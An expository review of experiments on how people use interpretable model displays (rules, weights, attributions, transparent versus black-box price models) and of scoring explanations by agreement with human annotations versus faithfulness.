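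Participants were faster when the rules spelled a concept out than when they used a name for it. Both teams had expected the opposite, because a name shortens the rules that use it and people remember more when they can group items into familiar units. But a named concept also adds a line for its definition, and the reader has to go back and forth between the definition and the rule. The test also put names at a disadvantage. In the 2019 experiments each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so the name saved little reading. Participants also had to learn arbitrary labels, such as "windy" for an alien that coughs or checks the news, whereas a doctor already knows what "hypotension" means. Lage and colleagues suggest repeating the test with familiar concepts and with concepts that the rules use more often.

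Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, none of the changes significantly affected it, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over the harder rules. However, Lage and colleagues analysed only the 367 of 900 participants who had answered a full set of practice questions correctly. The results therefore can't show how complexity affects the majority, who had trouble with the rules from the start.

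Participants also rated how hard each decision set was to use, and the ratings mostly followed response time. Ratings did worse in Hase and Bansal's experiment, where they did not predict who would get an item right, but that experiment compared them with correctness rather than speed. Lage and colleagues add that participants may have disliked slow questions because Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

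Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people generally got more of them wrong. The kinds of complexity ranked in the same order on both tasks, so Lage and colleagues propose that experimenters could use the quicker simulation task alone. That may be safe for comparing decision sets with each other, but it is less safe for comparing different forms of model.

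### One model in two forms

A model's size depends partly on how it is written. Suppose a bank approves a loan when at least three of five conditions hold. Written as a score, the model gives one point per condition and approves at three points. Written as rules, it needs ten rules, one for each combination of three conditions. Both versions give the same decision for every applicant. Rules can also have the advantage. "A and B, or C and D" takes two short rules, but no system of fixed points with a single threshold can reproduce it.

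Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people the same model either as rules or as a score. People relied more on the score, and they made more costly errors with it. When the score had non-integer coefficients, which made it look more complex, people behaved much as they did with the rules. In the bank example, this would be like awarding 1.1 points per condition and approving at 3.3, which leaves the logic unchanged.

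Their companion paper, *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024), reports that overreliance also varied across models that the researchers would have considered equally interpretable. Counting a model's rules or coefficients would not have revealed either result. To learn how people will use a model, experimenters have to test it in the form people will see.

### Seven ways to read rules and weights

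People may also use the same display in different ways. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained one neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms by edibility, each from six attributes. They approximated each network with a decision tree ("rules") and with a linear model ("weights"), in which the user multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. They chose test items so that each approximation matched its network on 90 per cent of them.

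To find out how people used these displays, the researchers asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted outputs and while they changed an attribute to get a different output. They identified seven strategies:

| Task | Display | Strategy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Rough arithmetic on the largest terms | Large numbers, or a total near zero |
| Predict | Weights | Judging by eye which attributes are high and which way they push | Needs several rounds of feedback |
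| Predict | Rules | Following the tree from the top | Forgotten attributes or thresholds |
| Change | Weights | Calculating how far to move one attribute | Unusable when the weights are hidden |
| Change | Weights | Estimating that move by eye | A poor sense of the weights |
| Change | Rules | Moving a value across a threshold in the tree | The network may switch at another value |
| Change | Either | Repeating an edit from an earlier item | The edit may not suit the new item |

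The main experiment had 340 online participants. Each predicted 40 outputs and then tried to flip 40 outputs, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. One group saw rules, another weights, and a third a mixture. The researchers also varied model size, using trees two or three levels deep and linear models with three or six weights, but this made no significant difference.

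The form of the explanation affected how well people predicted the model, and the better form depended on the data. On mushrooms, people who could see the rules predicted 78.7 per cent of outputs, against 65.6 per cent for people who could see the weights. On wine, people working from memory did better if they had learned weights (72.3 per cent) than rules (63.9 per cent). The mushroom data are less linear, which favours a tree, but the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Hiding the rules lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on wine and 15 on mushrooms, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Designers might therefore choose a different form depending on whether users can see the explanation or have to remember it.

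On the counterfactual task, people shown weights flipped 43.6 per cent of the wine outputs, while those shown rules flipped only 26.8 per cent. On mushrooms there was no significant difference, even though rules had been clearly better for prediction when people could see them. The simulation task alone would therefore have given an incomplete answer here.

The low figure for rules on wine is partly due to the explanation itself. The instructions were to change the attribute as little as possible, so someone who trusted the tree would move a value just past its threshold. If the network's boundary was further on, the output stayed the same, and that person got the item wrong despite reading the tree correctly.

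### What a cognitive model adds

A table of accuracies shows which display did better on which data. A cognitive model simulates the steps a person takes, so it can also suggest why one display did better and what might happen with a new one. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a cognitive model called CoXAM, which has a memory, a process that turns evidence into an answer, and a component that chooses between strategies. Items in the memory are easier to recall the more often and the more recently the user has needed them.

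For weights, the strength of the evidence is

e = |Σ wᵢxᵢ| / Σ |wᵢxᵢ|

where xᵢ is the value of attribute i and wᵢ is its weight. If the products are +5, +1 and −2, they sum to 4 and their sizes sum to 8, so e is 0.5. If they are +5 and −4, e is only 1/9. The model then takes longer and makes more mistakes, like the student who found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero.

Each strategy s has a value:

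V(s) = U(s) − γT(s)

U is the chance of getting the item right, T is the expected time, and γ is the penalty per second. For the group that saw both displays, the model estimated 9.1 seconds for following the wine tree and 11.1 seconds for judging the weights by eye. The model selected the first strategy because it was faster, even though the second was slightly more accurate. With a γ of 0.02, for example, the two extra seconds would be worthwhile only if they raised accuracy by more than four percentage points.

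The simulation also gave separate results for judging by eye and rough arithmetic, two strategies that the overall score for weights combines. On wine, judging by eye was right 73.3 per cent of the time, while arithmetic was right 48.1 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. On mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 62.7 per cent against 52.8 for judging by eye. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the larger numbers in the wine data, which are harder to handle mentally. A designer could teach wine users to judge by eye without changing the explanation.

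Across 12 combinations of data, display and visibility, simulated and human accuracies correlated at 0.91 for prediction and 0.72 for the counterfactual task. This agreement is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers had fitted its settings to the same people's answers. They also inferred people's strategies in the large experiment from those answers, since nobody was thinking aloud. The model plausibly explains the results, but trying it on a new display would test it better.

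*CoAX* (2026), by the same researchers, applied this approach to feature attributions. Some participants saw signed scores, which show which label each attribute pushed towards. Others saw only how important each attribute was, with negative scores set to zero. In a think-aloud study with 20 students, everyone who saw signed scores added them up, at least roughly. Without the signs, some students guessed the directions from earlier examples and then added up the scores, and some recalled cases that were similar on the most important attributes. One student looked only at the scores and predicted the first label whenever "vinegar taint" mattered more than alcohol.

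In the main experiment, with 335 participants, ignoring the scores was the best-fitting strategy in 22 to 35 per cent of the sessions that showed unsigned scores. Removing the minus signs simplifies the display, but it also removes the information that had led everyone to the same sensible strategy.

However, the high accuracy with signed scores may come from label leakage, since people can work out the output by adding up the bars. The tests without explanations are more informative. In those tests, people who had trained with either kind of score generally did better than people who had never seen any scores, so they had retained something from the training.

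Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran experiments with only simulated users. With signed scores, these users became more accurate as the number of attributes rose from one to nine, contrary to the idea that fewer attributes are easier to use. But the simulation assumes that people can add up every bar, and a real person might lose track. The researchers offer the result as a hypothesis to test with people.

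### From small rule sets to large networks

Apart from a few lines of definitions, none of these displays had more than ten rules or six attributes. In the alien experiments, the rules were the whole system, so a person who applied them correctly was always right. With a large network, people have to rely on a summary, and a designer can learn from these experiments only how easy the summary is to use. A regulariser that shortens the summary may also make it less faithful, and people will then quickly and confidently predict the wrong output, as they could with the wine tree.

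With images and long texts, people must first work out what the features represent, a step that none of the models of reasoning described here includes. A table already has a row labelled "alcohol", but someone looking at a heat map has to work out whether the bright patch stands for an animal's ear, its outline or the grass behind it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that their models would need a separate component for this.

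The most relevant result for large networks is that new concepts slow readers down. Some methods explain a network through a list of concepts it has learned, and the user may have to learn many of them at once. In a set of rules about alien food, an arbitrary definition slowed attentive readers by five or more seconds, so a list of fifty unfamiliar concepts is unlikely to be easy to use, even if each entry is short. The five-second figure will not carry over to large networks, and familiar concepts may slow readers much less, so developers of these methods would have to measure the delay with their own users.

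## Does being able to predict a model help people use it?

People who take a model's advice can usually see its output, so they don't need to predict it. Researchers care about prediction because someone who can predict a model presumably knows how it works, and should be better at telling when to follow it and when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 participants (preprint 2018, published 2021). Several results contradicted the hypotheses they had registered before each experiment.

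### The same advice in four displays

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. The researchers chose property because many people have thought about buying a home. The screen listed eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

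The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage, the best predictors) or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients (a clear model) or did not (a black box). This made four groups, and the first two experiments also had a fifth group with no model.

As the main control, everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices. Two models would normally predict different prices for some apartments, and people might then follow one more closely just because its prices looked more sensible. To prevent this, the researchers gave the eight-feature model the same constant and coefficients for bathrooms and square footage as the two-feature model, and fitted only the other six coefficients. They rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded predictions matched. The models were also about equally accurate, both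 explaining 82 per cent of the variation in prices. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from the display.

This control also limits what the experiments can show, because it removes a trade-off that designers may face. In areas such as image recognition, large models tend to be more accurate than small ones, so a designer may have to give up accuracy to get a simple model.

Participants saw all eight features of each apartment whichever model they had, so those with the two-feature model had information that the model didn't use. Decision researchers call this the broken-leg problem, after a story about a model that predicts very accurately whether people will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person.

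### Four ways to score an answer

Suppose an apartment sold for $1,000,000 and the model predicts $1,200,000. Before seeing that prediction, a participant guesses that the model will predict $1,100,000. She first estimates the selling price at $800,000, then raises her estimate to $900,000 after seeing the model's prediction. The table shows her scores on all four measures, though no single experiment collected all of these answers.

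| Measure | What it compares | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | The model's price and her guess at it | $100,000 |
| Deviation | The model's price and her final estimate | $300,000 |
| Prediction error | The selling price and her final estimate | $100,000 |
| Weight of advice | How far she moved and how far away the model was | 0.25 |

The first three are plain differences, ignoring the sign. Weight of advice is a ratio that psychologists use in research on advice-taking:

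weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Here it is $100,000 / $400,000 = 0.25. Someone who adopts the model's price scores 1, and someone who splits the difference scores 0.5.

Deviation cannot distinguish people who moved towards the model from people who roughly agreed with it all along. A participant whose first and final estimates were both $900,000 would have the same deviation of $300,000, but a weight of advice of 0. Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's price, so the researchers left those cases out. Their definition also ignores direction, so a participant who lowered their estimate from $800,000 to $700,000 in response to the model would score 0.25 too.

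A large deviation from the model can improve a person's estimate. The participant in the example strayed $300,000 from the model's prediction and came closer to the selling price. The researchers treat following the model as beneficial on ordinary apartments because it was more accurate than people on average, but it still made large errors on some of them. One three-bedroom apartment sold for about $560,000 more than the two-feature model predicted.

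### Better prediction, no better use

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and paid each a flat $2.50. Participants practised on ten apartments. For each one, they estimated the price while looking at the model's prediction, then saw the actual sale price. They were then tested on twelve more apartments. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for the first ten test apartments, which were all ordinary.

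| Display | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people predicted the clear two-feature model best (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). They predicted the clear eight-feature model worst, so seeing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them.

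Even $132,000 is a large error for such a simple calculation. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. Anyone who did this calculation would have been off by at most $50,000, the largest error that rounding could cause. The model is simulatable in Lipton's strict sense, but many participants evidently guessed.

Predicting the model better did not lead people to follow it more closely. In the registered comparison, the gap between people's estimates and the model's prices hardly differed between the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature model (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). This null result is informative because the study had so many participants. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the clear, simple model brought people closer to its prices by at most about $10,000, less than 1 per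 cent of the average selling price of $1.2 million.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report no significant differences in how closely the four groups followed the model, but their appendix reports a small effect of transparency (p = 0.016). On average, the estimates of people who saw coefficients were about $12,000 further from the model's than those of people who did not.

All four groups that had a model made smaller errors than the group without one (t(1245) = 15.28, p < 0.001). The display made little difference, as the errors of the best and worst of these four groups differed by only $16,000. On average, people in every group would have done better by copying the model, whose error on these ten apartments averages about $178,000, based on the published table of prices.

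New York's prices are unusually high, and participants from elsewhere may have had trouble judging them. In the second experiment, with 750 new participants, the researchers divided prices and maintenance fees by ten to match the rest of the country. People again predicted the clear two-feature model best (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001), but again followed it no more closely than the black-box eight-feature model (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626).

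In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people with the black-box eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant (p = 0.303).

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two test apartments showed whether people would notice a large mistake. To find apartments that the model would get wrong, the researchers exploited its coefficients. Each bathroom adds $350,000 however small the apartment is, so the model was bound to overprice a tiny apartment with many bathrooms. They made one up, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

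3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had only one bathroom. It adds the other $700,000 for two more bathrooms, which would leave little living space. The number of bathrooms is a good guide to the price of ordinary apartments, probably because large and expensive homes have more of them. But a linear model adds up the value of each feature separately, so it cannot account for how many bathrooms suit an apartment of a given size. The eight-feature model has the same flaw and gives $1,475,960. Participants saw a prediction of $1.5 million from both models.

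The other unusual apartment was a real one, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. The eight-feature model's price was about $90,000 lower, so for this apartment only comparisons between clear and black-box displays of the same model are fair.

The researchers suspected that people who could see the coefficients would be better at correcting such mistakes, but they were worse. The groups' average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people with clear models stayed closer to the model's estimate of $1.5 million than people with black boxes did (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The second experiment had the same result (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

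For the real apartment, deviation from the model did not differ significantly between clear and black-box displays in either experiment, but people with clear models made larger prediction errors in both (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). Both results are possible because the model's price was too high, so only a lower estimate was a correction, while deviation counts estimates above and below the model's price the same way. Participants who had no model priced this apartment more accurately than those who had one (t(1245) = −7.99, p < 0.001 in the first experiment).

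People with the clear two-feature model could see that each bathroom added $350,000 and that the apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom, which was all the information they needed to find the mistake. They could predict the model's output just by applying the coefficient, but to correct it they also had to ask whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment.

### When people estimate first

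The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured weight of advice in case deviation had hidden an effect. People first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments without knowing there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, with their first estimate and the model's price on the screen, and gave a final estimate. They did not have to guess the model's output this time.

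The researchers collected all the first estimates in advance because of a result from their pilot, in which participants gave a first estimate for one apartment, saw the model's price for it, revised their estimate and moved on to the next. Those with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates that were closer to the model's prices, which they had not yet seen (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments and were applying them. Being able to predict a model could therefore help people by letting them apply its rule to an apartment for which they had no advice, though they would also repeat its mistakes.

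The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both clear models, 0.55 for the black box with two features and 0.60 for the black box with eight. The registered comparison between the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature model was again not significant (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). An extra group saw the black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them a weight of 0.61, so the label made no difference either.

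But the appendix again reports an effect of transparency when all four groups are compared, and this one is statistically stronger (p = 0.001). People who saw coefficients gave the model more weight, and their final estimates were about $12,000 closer to its prices. In the first experiment, the estimates of people who saw coefficients were about $12,000 further from the model's prices. Neither effect comes from the registered comparison, and an effect of 1 per cent of the price that changes direction between experiments is weak evidence. Still, the overall conclusion that transparency made no difference to how closely people followed the model oversimplifies these results.

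The harm from transparency did not appear in this experiment. People with clear models deviated from the model's predicted price about as much as people with black boxes, both for the apartment with two bathrooms (p = 0.337) and for the one with three (p = 0.847).

### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload partly explains why the harm appeared in the first two experiments but not in the third. People with clear models had so many numbers on the screen that they overlooked how odd the apartment was. In the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment without a model, so they had a better chance of noticing.

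The other part is anchoring, people's tendency to keep an estimate close to a number they already have in mind. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess at the model's output was still on the screen. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its output well, so they were looking at a high number for the three-bathroom apartment. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, which pulled their own estimates in the right direction. In the third experiment, everyone instead saw their own first estimate, made before they knew about the model. If this account is right, predicting the model well made it harder for people to correct it.

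The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out the guess, which removed the anchor. Everyone saw the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box. Participants first saw five ordinary test apartments, then two strange ones in random order, with an ordinary apartment between them. One was the three-bathroom apartment, and the other, even stranger, had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a red message above the two strange apartments warning of an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and a line below asking them to take it into account. The table shows the average estimates.

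| Apartment | Model's price | Clear, no warning | Black box, no warning | Clear, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people with the clear model again corrected it less than people with the black box did, by about $110,000 for each apartment (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). The warning lowered estimates for both apartments (t(791) = −4.72 and t(795) = −5.00, both p < 0.001). Among people who saw the warning, the difference between the clear model and the black box was no longer significant (p = 0.996 for the larger apartment and p = 0.101 for the smaller).

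The harm appeared even though nobody had guessed the model's output, so it does not depend on anchoring to that guess. Anchoring may still have made the harm worse in the first two experiments. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group that did make the guess.

Overload is harder to confirm. The clear model in this experiment showed only two coefficients and a constant. If the amount of information were the problem, eight coefficients should do more harm than two, but in the first experiment the number of features had no significant effect on how far people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.288). The researchers point out that in the first two experiments, participants who saw the clear eight-feature model, which showed the most information, were worst at predicting the model, followed it least and made the largest errors. However, they ran these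 comparisons only after inspecting the graphs. That model also had a negative coefficient for total rooms, which they concede participants may have taken for a mistake.

The warning also did more than draw attention to the three bathrooms. It called the apartment unusual and asked participants to allow for that. This would probably have lowered the estimate even of a participant who had noticed the bathrooms but was persuaded to accept $1.5 million because she could see how the sum came out. The experiment therefore cannot show whether participants were overloaded or persuaded, because the researchers did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned. Asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would have been a simple check.

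The evidence that the warning removes the harm is also stronger for the larger apartment than for the smaller one. A significant difference in one condition and a non-significant difference in another do not prove that the conditions differ. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics suggests that the warning narrowed the gap by about 2.5 standard errors for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it narrowed the gap by less than 1.5, which could easily be due to chance.

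Estimating first could plausibly explain why the third experiment showed no harm, but so could other differences. Participants also saw every apartment twice, did not guess the model's output, and practised on three apartments instead of ten. Because they practised without the model, they had never seen its prices next to real ones and may have been more willing to doubt it. No experiment tested these differences separately.

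The researchers left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment because the number of features had not seemed to matter much for correcting mistakes. Their appendix gives some reason to doubt this, since the number of features significantly affected deviation for the three-bathroom apartment in the third experiment (p = 0.001).

### How far the findings reach

The participants were laypeople who were paid a flat rate, so they earned nothing extra for an accurate estimate or for finding a mistake. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment at once, whether or not the screen showed coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that other users, tasks and models might give other results. They argue that their black-box displays represent complex models, since participants could not know that the hidden model was a simple regression. This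 is fair for the black box but not for the clear display, because a deep network has too many weights to show on a screen. These experiments therefore do not show how a summary of such a network would affect users.

The conclusion about mistakes comes from only three apartments, all of which the model overprices because of the same coefficient. Having thousands of participants makes the averages precise, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other kinds of mistakes. For example, a model might overprice an apartment with a leaking roof because it has no information about the building's condition. Seeing the coefficients might help users catch that mistake, since they would show that the model doesn't take condition into account.

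Two of the three apartments have no true price, so the researchers could only treat a lower estimate as a better one. Lower estimates surely were better, but the size of the remaining error is unknown. One of the practice apartments, with one bedroom, one bathroom and 750 square feet, sold for $849,000, and the similar one with two bathrooms sold for $649,000. If the made-up apartment of 726 square feet is worth anything like that, even the people who saw the warning overpriced it by hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the warning removed the difference between the two displays but left most of the error.

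Based on their results, the researchers suggest, as ideas to test, warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. In the experiment, the warning was always right because the researchers had made up the unusual apartments. In practice, a second model would have to detect unusual cases, and it would miss some and raise false alarms about ordinary ones. Users who had seen many false alarms might stop reading the warnings.

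A clear model can still be useful. The researchers could construct the three-bathroom apartment because they could see the coefficient for bathrooms. Their participants saw the same number, but were pricing one apartment after another. Seeing inside a model may help someone looking for its faults much more than someone trying to make a decision. The researchers also mention that policy makers may demand transparency from a model that aids judicial decisions, to be sure it does not rely on race.

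### Later tests

The second experiment closely replicated the first, but the same team ran both. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published the data and code for all four experiments, so anyone can check the analysis. The later studies described here test the same ideas but are not direct replications, because they changed the task, the model or the measure.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) comes closest. Its participants predicted demand for bicycles with either a white-box model, which came with plots of how each feature affected the prediction, or a black-box model. The average error was 108.75 with the white box and 115.90 with the black box, a difference of about 6 per cent that was not significant. The white-box groups had the lower average whether or not people could adjust the model's predictions, so a small benefit remains possible. As with the apartments,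 people generally struggled to predict more accurately than the model. This matches the first two experiments on ordinary apartments, where the display made little difference to accuracy.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice about cars from an AI system that combined several kinds of input. Some of them also saw what the system had concluded from each kind separately. This made them more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, and no better at telling them apart. The greater acceptance of wrong advice matches the result for the three-bathroom apartment. The greater acceptance of right advice differs from the result of the first apartment experiment, but resembles the extra weight people gave to clear models in the third experiment.

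A field study at a large multinational fashion company had the opposite result. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one. According to MIT Sloan, decision makers accepted the uninterpretable model's advice more often, partly because it was harder to question. These employees could compare a model's reasoning with their own knowledge of the field, which most people in an online experiment can't do. That may be why seeing the model's workings lowered acceptance at the company but raised it in the car study, though the studies differed in many other ways.

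The studies therefore disagree about whether seeing how a model works makes people follow it more or less, and none found that it made people clearly better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests this is because the display showed how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car itself, a reason that also fits the apartment results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation highlighted where the AI's route through a maze crossed a wall. That error is visible at a glance, whereas a coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom, which is reasonable for most apartments, looks wrong only when someone compares it with the number of bedrooms.

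## Agreement with human annotations

Experiments on prediction and advice need new participants for every new explanation. It is cheaper to ask people once to mark which parts of an input matter, then score any number of explanations by how closely they match those marks. People might outline the cat in a photograph, or underline the words that make a film review negative. A feature attribution scores well if it highlights the same pixels or words.

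Scoring an explanation by its agreement with human annotations doesn't require anyone to use the explanation or predict anything from it. These scores measure plausibility, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classifies them as such.

### Reviewing an explanation or marking the input

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) distinguishes two ways of collecting people's views. The first is to have people review existing explanations. They might pick the best of several, or correct one by removing features they consider wrong and adding features it lacks. The size of the correction then measures the quality of the original. Reviews allow methods to be compared directly, but the judgements apply only to the explanations that people saw. Seeing an explanation may also bias people. For example, someone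 who sees a heat map that highlights a cat's tail may then accept the tail as good evidence.

The other way, which Mohseni and Ragan call "feedforward", is to show people only the input and its label and have them mark the features relevant to that label. Since the marks do not depend on any explanation, researchers can reuse them to test explanation methods developed later.

Mohseni and Ragan built their benchmark the second way. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, five from each of 20 categories. Ten participants went through all the photographs on a tablet and outlined the area that mattered most for recognising the object. Adding up the ten outlines for each photograph gave a weighted mask, in which a pixel counts for more if more people included it. For text, two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted the important words in newsgroup posts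 about electronics and medicine.

To try out the benchmark, Mohseni and Ragan used LIME to explain the outputs of Google's image network Inception v3 on the 100 photographs. Precision, the share of LIME's highlighted pixels that people had also marked, was 0.39. Recall, the share of people's pixels that LIME highlighted, was 0.58. They took the low precision as a sign that LIME was highlighting irrelevant regions, such as two patches outside the cat in one photograph. But LIME was right to highlight those patches if the network had used them, which Mohseni and Ragan did not check.

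### A score without a cut-off

*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) enlarged the benchmark to four datasets: 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, 100 from ImageNet, 200 newsgroup posts and 200 film reviews. Ten Mechanical Turk workers marked each item. The masks again had weights, and workers tended to mark the face in pictures of animals.

The researchers scored each saliency map by its mean absolute error, the average difference between the map and the human mask:

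MAE = (|h₁ − s₁| + |h₂ − s₂| + … + |hₙ − sₙ|) / n

Here hᵢ is the weight of pixel i in the human mask, sᵢ is its weight in the saliency map, and n is the number of pixels. In a picture of four pixels, the calculation might look like this:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mask | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Saliency map | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

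The differences add up to 1, so the error is 1/4 = 0.25. Subtracting the error from 1 gives an agreement score of 0.75.

Unlike mean absolute error, many overlap scores need a cut-off to decide which pixels count as highlighted. The most common is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels highlighted in both pictures divided by the number highlighted in at least one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the human mask above has two highlighted pixels and the saliency map has the same two plus one more, so the IoU is 2/3. With a cut-off of 0.6, the saliency map has no highlighted pixels, so the IoU is 0.

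However, it gives credit for empty background. Suppose a picture has 100 pixels and people fully mark ten of them. A blank map has an error of only 0.1, and a map that fully highlights ten wrong pixels has an error of 0.2. A map with no overlap has an error of 1 only if every pixel is fully highlighted in either the map or the human annotation, though Mohseni and colleagues state this without the condition. Maps of small objects can therefore score well without matching what people marked. The researchers also calculated separate errors for background and object, which makes this easier to spot.

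### Outlines and ratings

An outline of the object, with equal weight everywhere inside it, is easier to obtain than marks from ten people. To test whether the marks add anything, Mohseni and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and scored each map against both the outline and the marks. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896, so they would rank the maps in much the same order, although a statistical test showed that they were not interchangeable.

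The researchers then asked 200 Mechanical Turk workers to rate, from 1 to 10, how well the AI was explaining the animal in each picture. The workers did not use the maps for a task, so their ratings do not measure how satisfied users would be with a system they had worked with. The ratings correlated more strongly with scores from the weighted human masks (0.428) than with scores from outlines (0.268), perhaps because annotators and raters both cared about faces. Even the mask scores accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in ratings.

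Part of the gap comes from the raters. No rating was lower than 3, although several maps had agreement scores below 0.3. Most of these maps highlighted only one animal in a picture of several. Raters also gave LIME's blocky maps lower ratings than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the agreement scores did not explain the difference.

The raters were more lenient towards highlighted background than towards missed parts of the animal. The evidence for this is indirect. It comes from dividing the pictures by type of error and comparing the slopes of the lines relating ratings to errors, which were −0.121 for background errors and −0.306 for missed parts. A slope also depends on how much the errors vary, so inattention to the background may not fully explain the difference.

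### The case against overlap as a test of faithfulness

A high overlap score is easily mistaken for evidence that an explanation is faithful. The argument against this inference has four steps:

1. Annotators mark the evidence they would use themselves, without knowing anything about the model.
2. A faithful explanation shows the evidence that the model used.
3. A model may use different evidence from people, including the background.
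4. A faithful explanation of such a model will therefore overlap poorly with people's marks, while an unfaithful one that highlights the object will overlap well.

The husky classifier from the first experiment, which responded to snow, fits this pattern. Suppose that the first two pixels of the four-pixel picture show the animal and the last two show snow, and that the human mask is still 1, 0.5, 0, 0. A faithful map, 0, 0, 1, 1, has an error of 0.875, while a map that highlights the animal, 1, 1, 0, 0, has an error of 0.125. A researcher who chose the map with the lower error would discard the one that shows what is wrong with the classifier.

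*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) applies the first step to every score that compares explanations with prior knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for keeping human labels out of tests of faithfulness because people need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its correct outputs. If the classifier calls a husky a wolf, human annotations showing why the animal is a husky don't explain why the classifier output "wolf".

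The Mohseni benchmark makes the problem worse for images. In both versions, the researchers cut the human masks off at the exact outline of the object to remove pixels that people had included by drawing imprecisely. This also removes any background that annotators marked on purpose, such as the rails under a train, so a map can never score higher by highlighting background, even when the background is useful for recognising the object. They did not filter the text in this way.

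Mohseni and colleagues say their benchmark is not meant to measure fidelity, and they assume the explanations they score are already faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had listed the 2018 version of their paper among those that do not name the criterion they are evaluating.

An explanation can score well even when it barely depends on the model. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, point out that some methods act as edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture and barely respond to changes in the network's parameters. Since objects have edges, their maps can closely match human annotations. Looking at the maps doesn't reveal the fault either. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) repeats a warning that people who do so are prone to confirmation bias and may mistake the edges for the reason behind the output.

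### Measuring both properties on text

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made it possible to compare agreement and faithfulness on the same texts. The benchmark combines seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against sources, and determining from a medical article whether a treatment worked.

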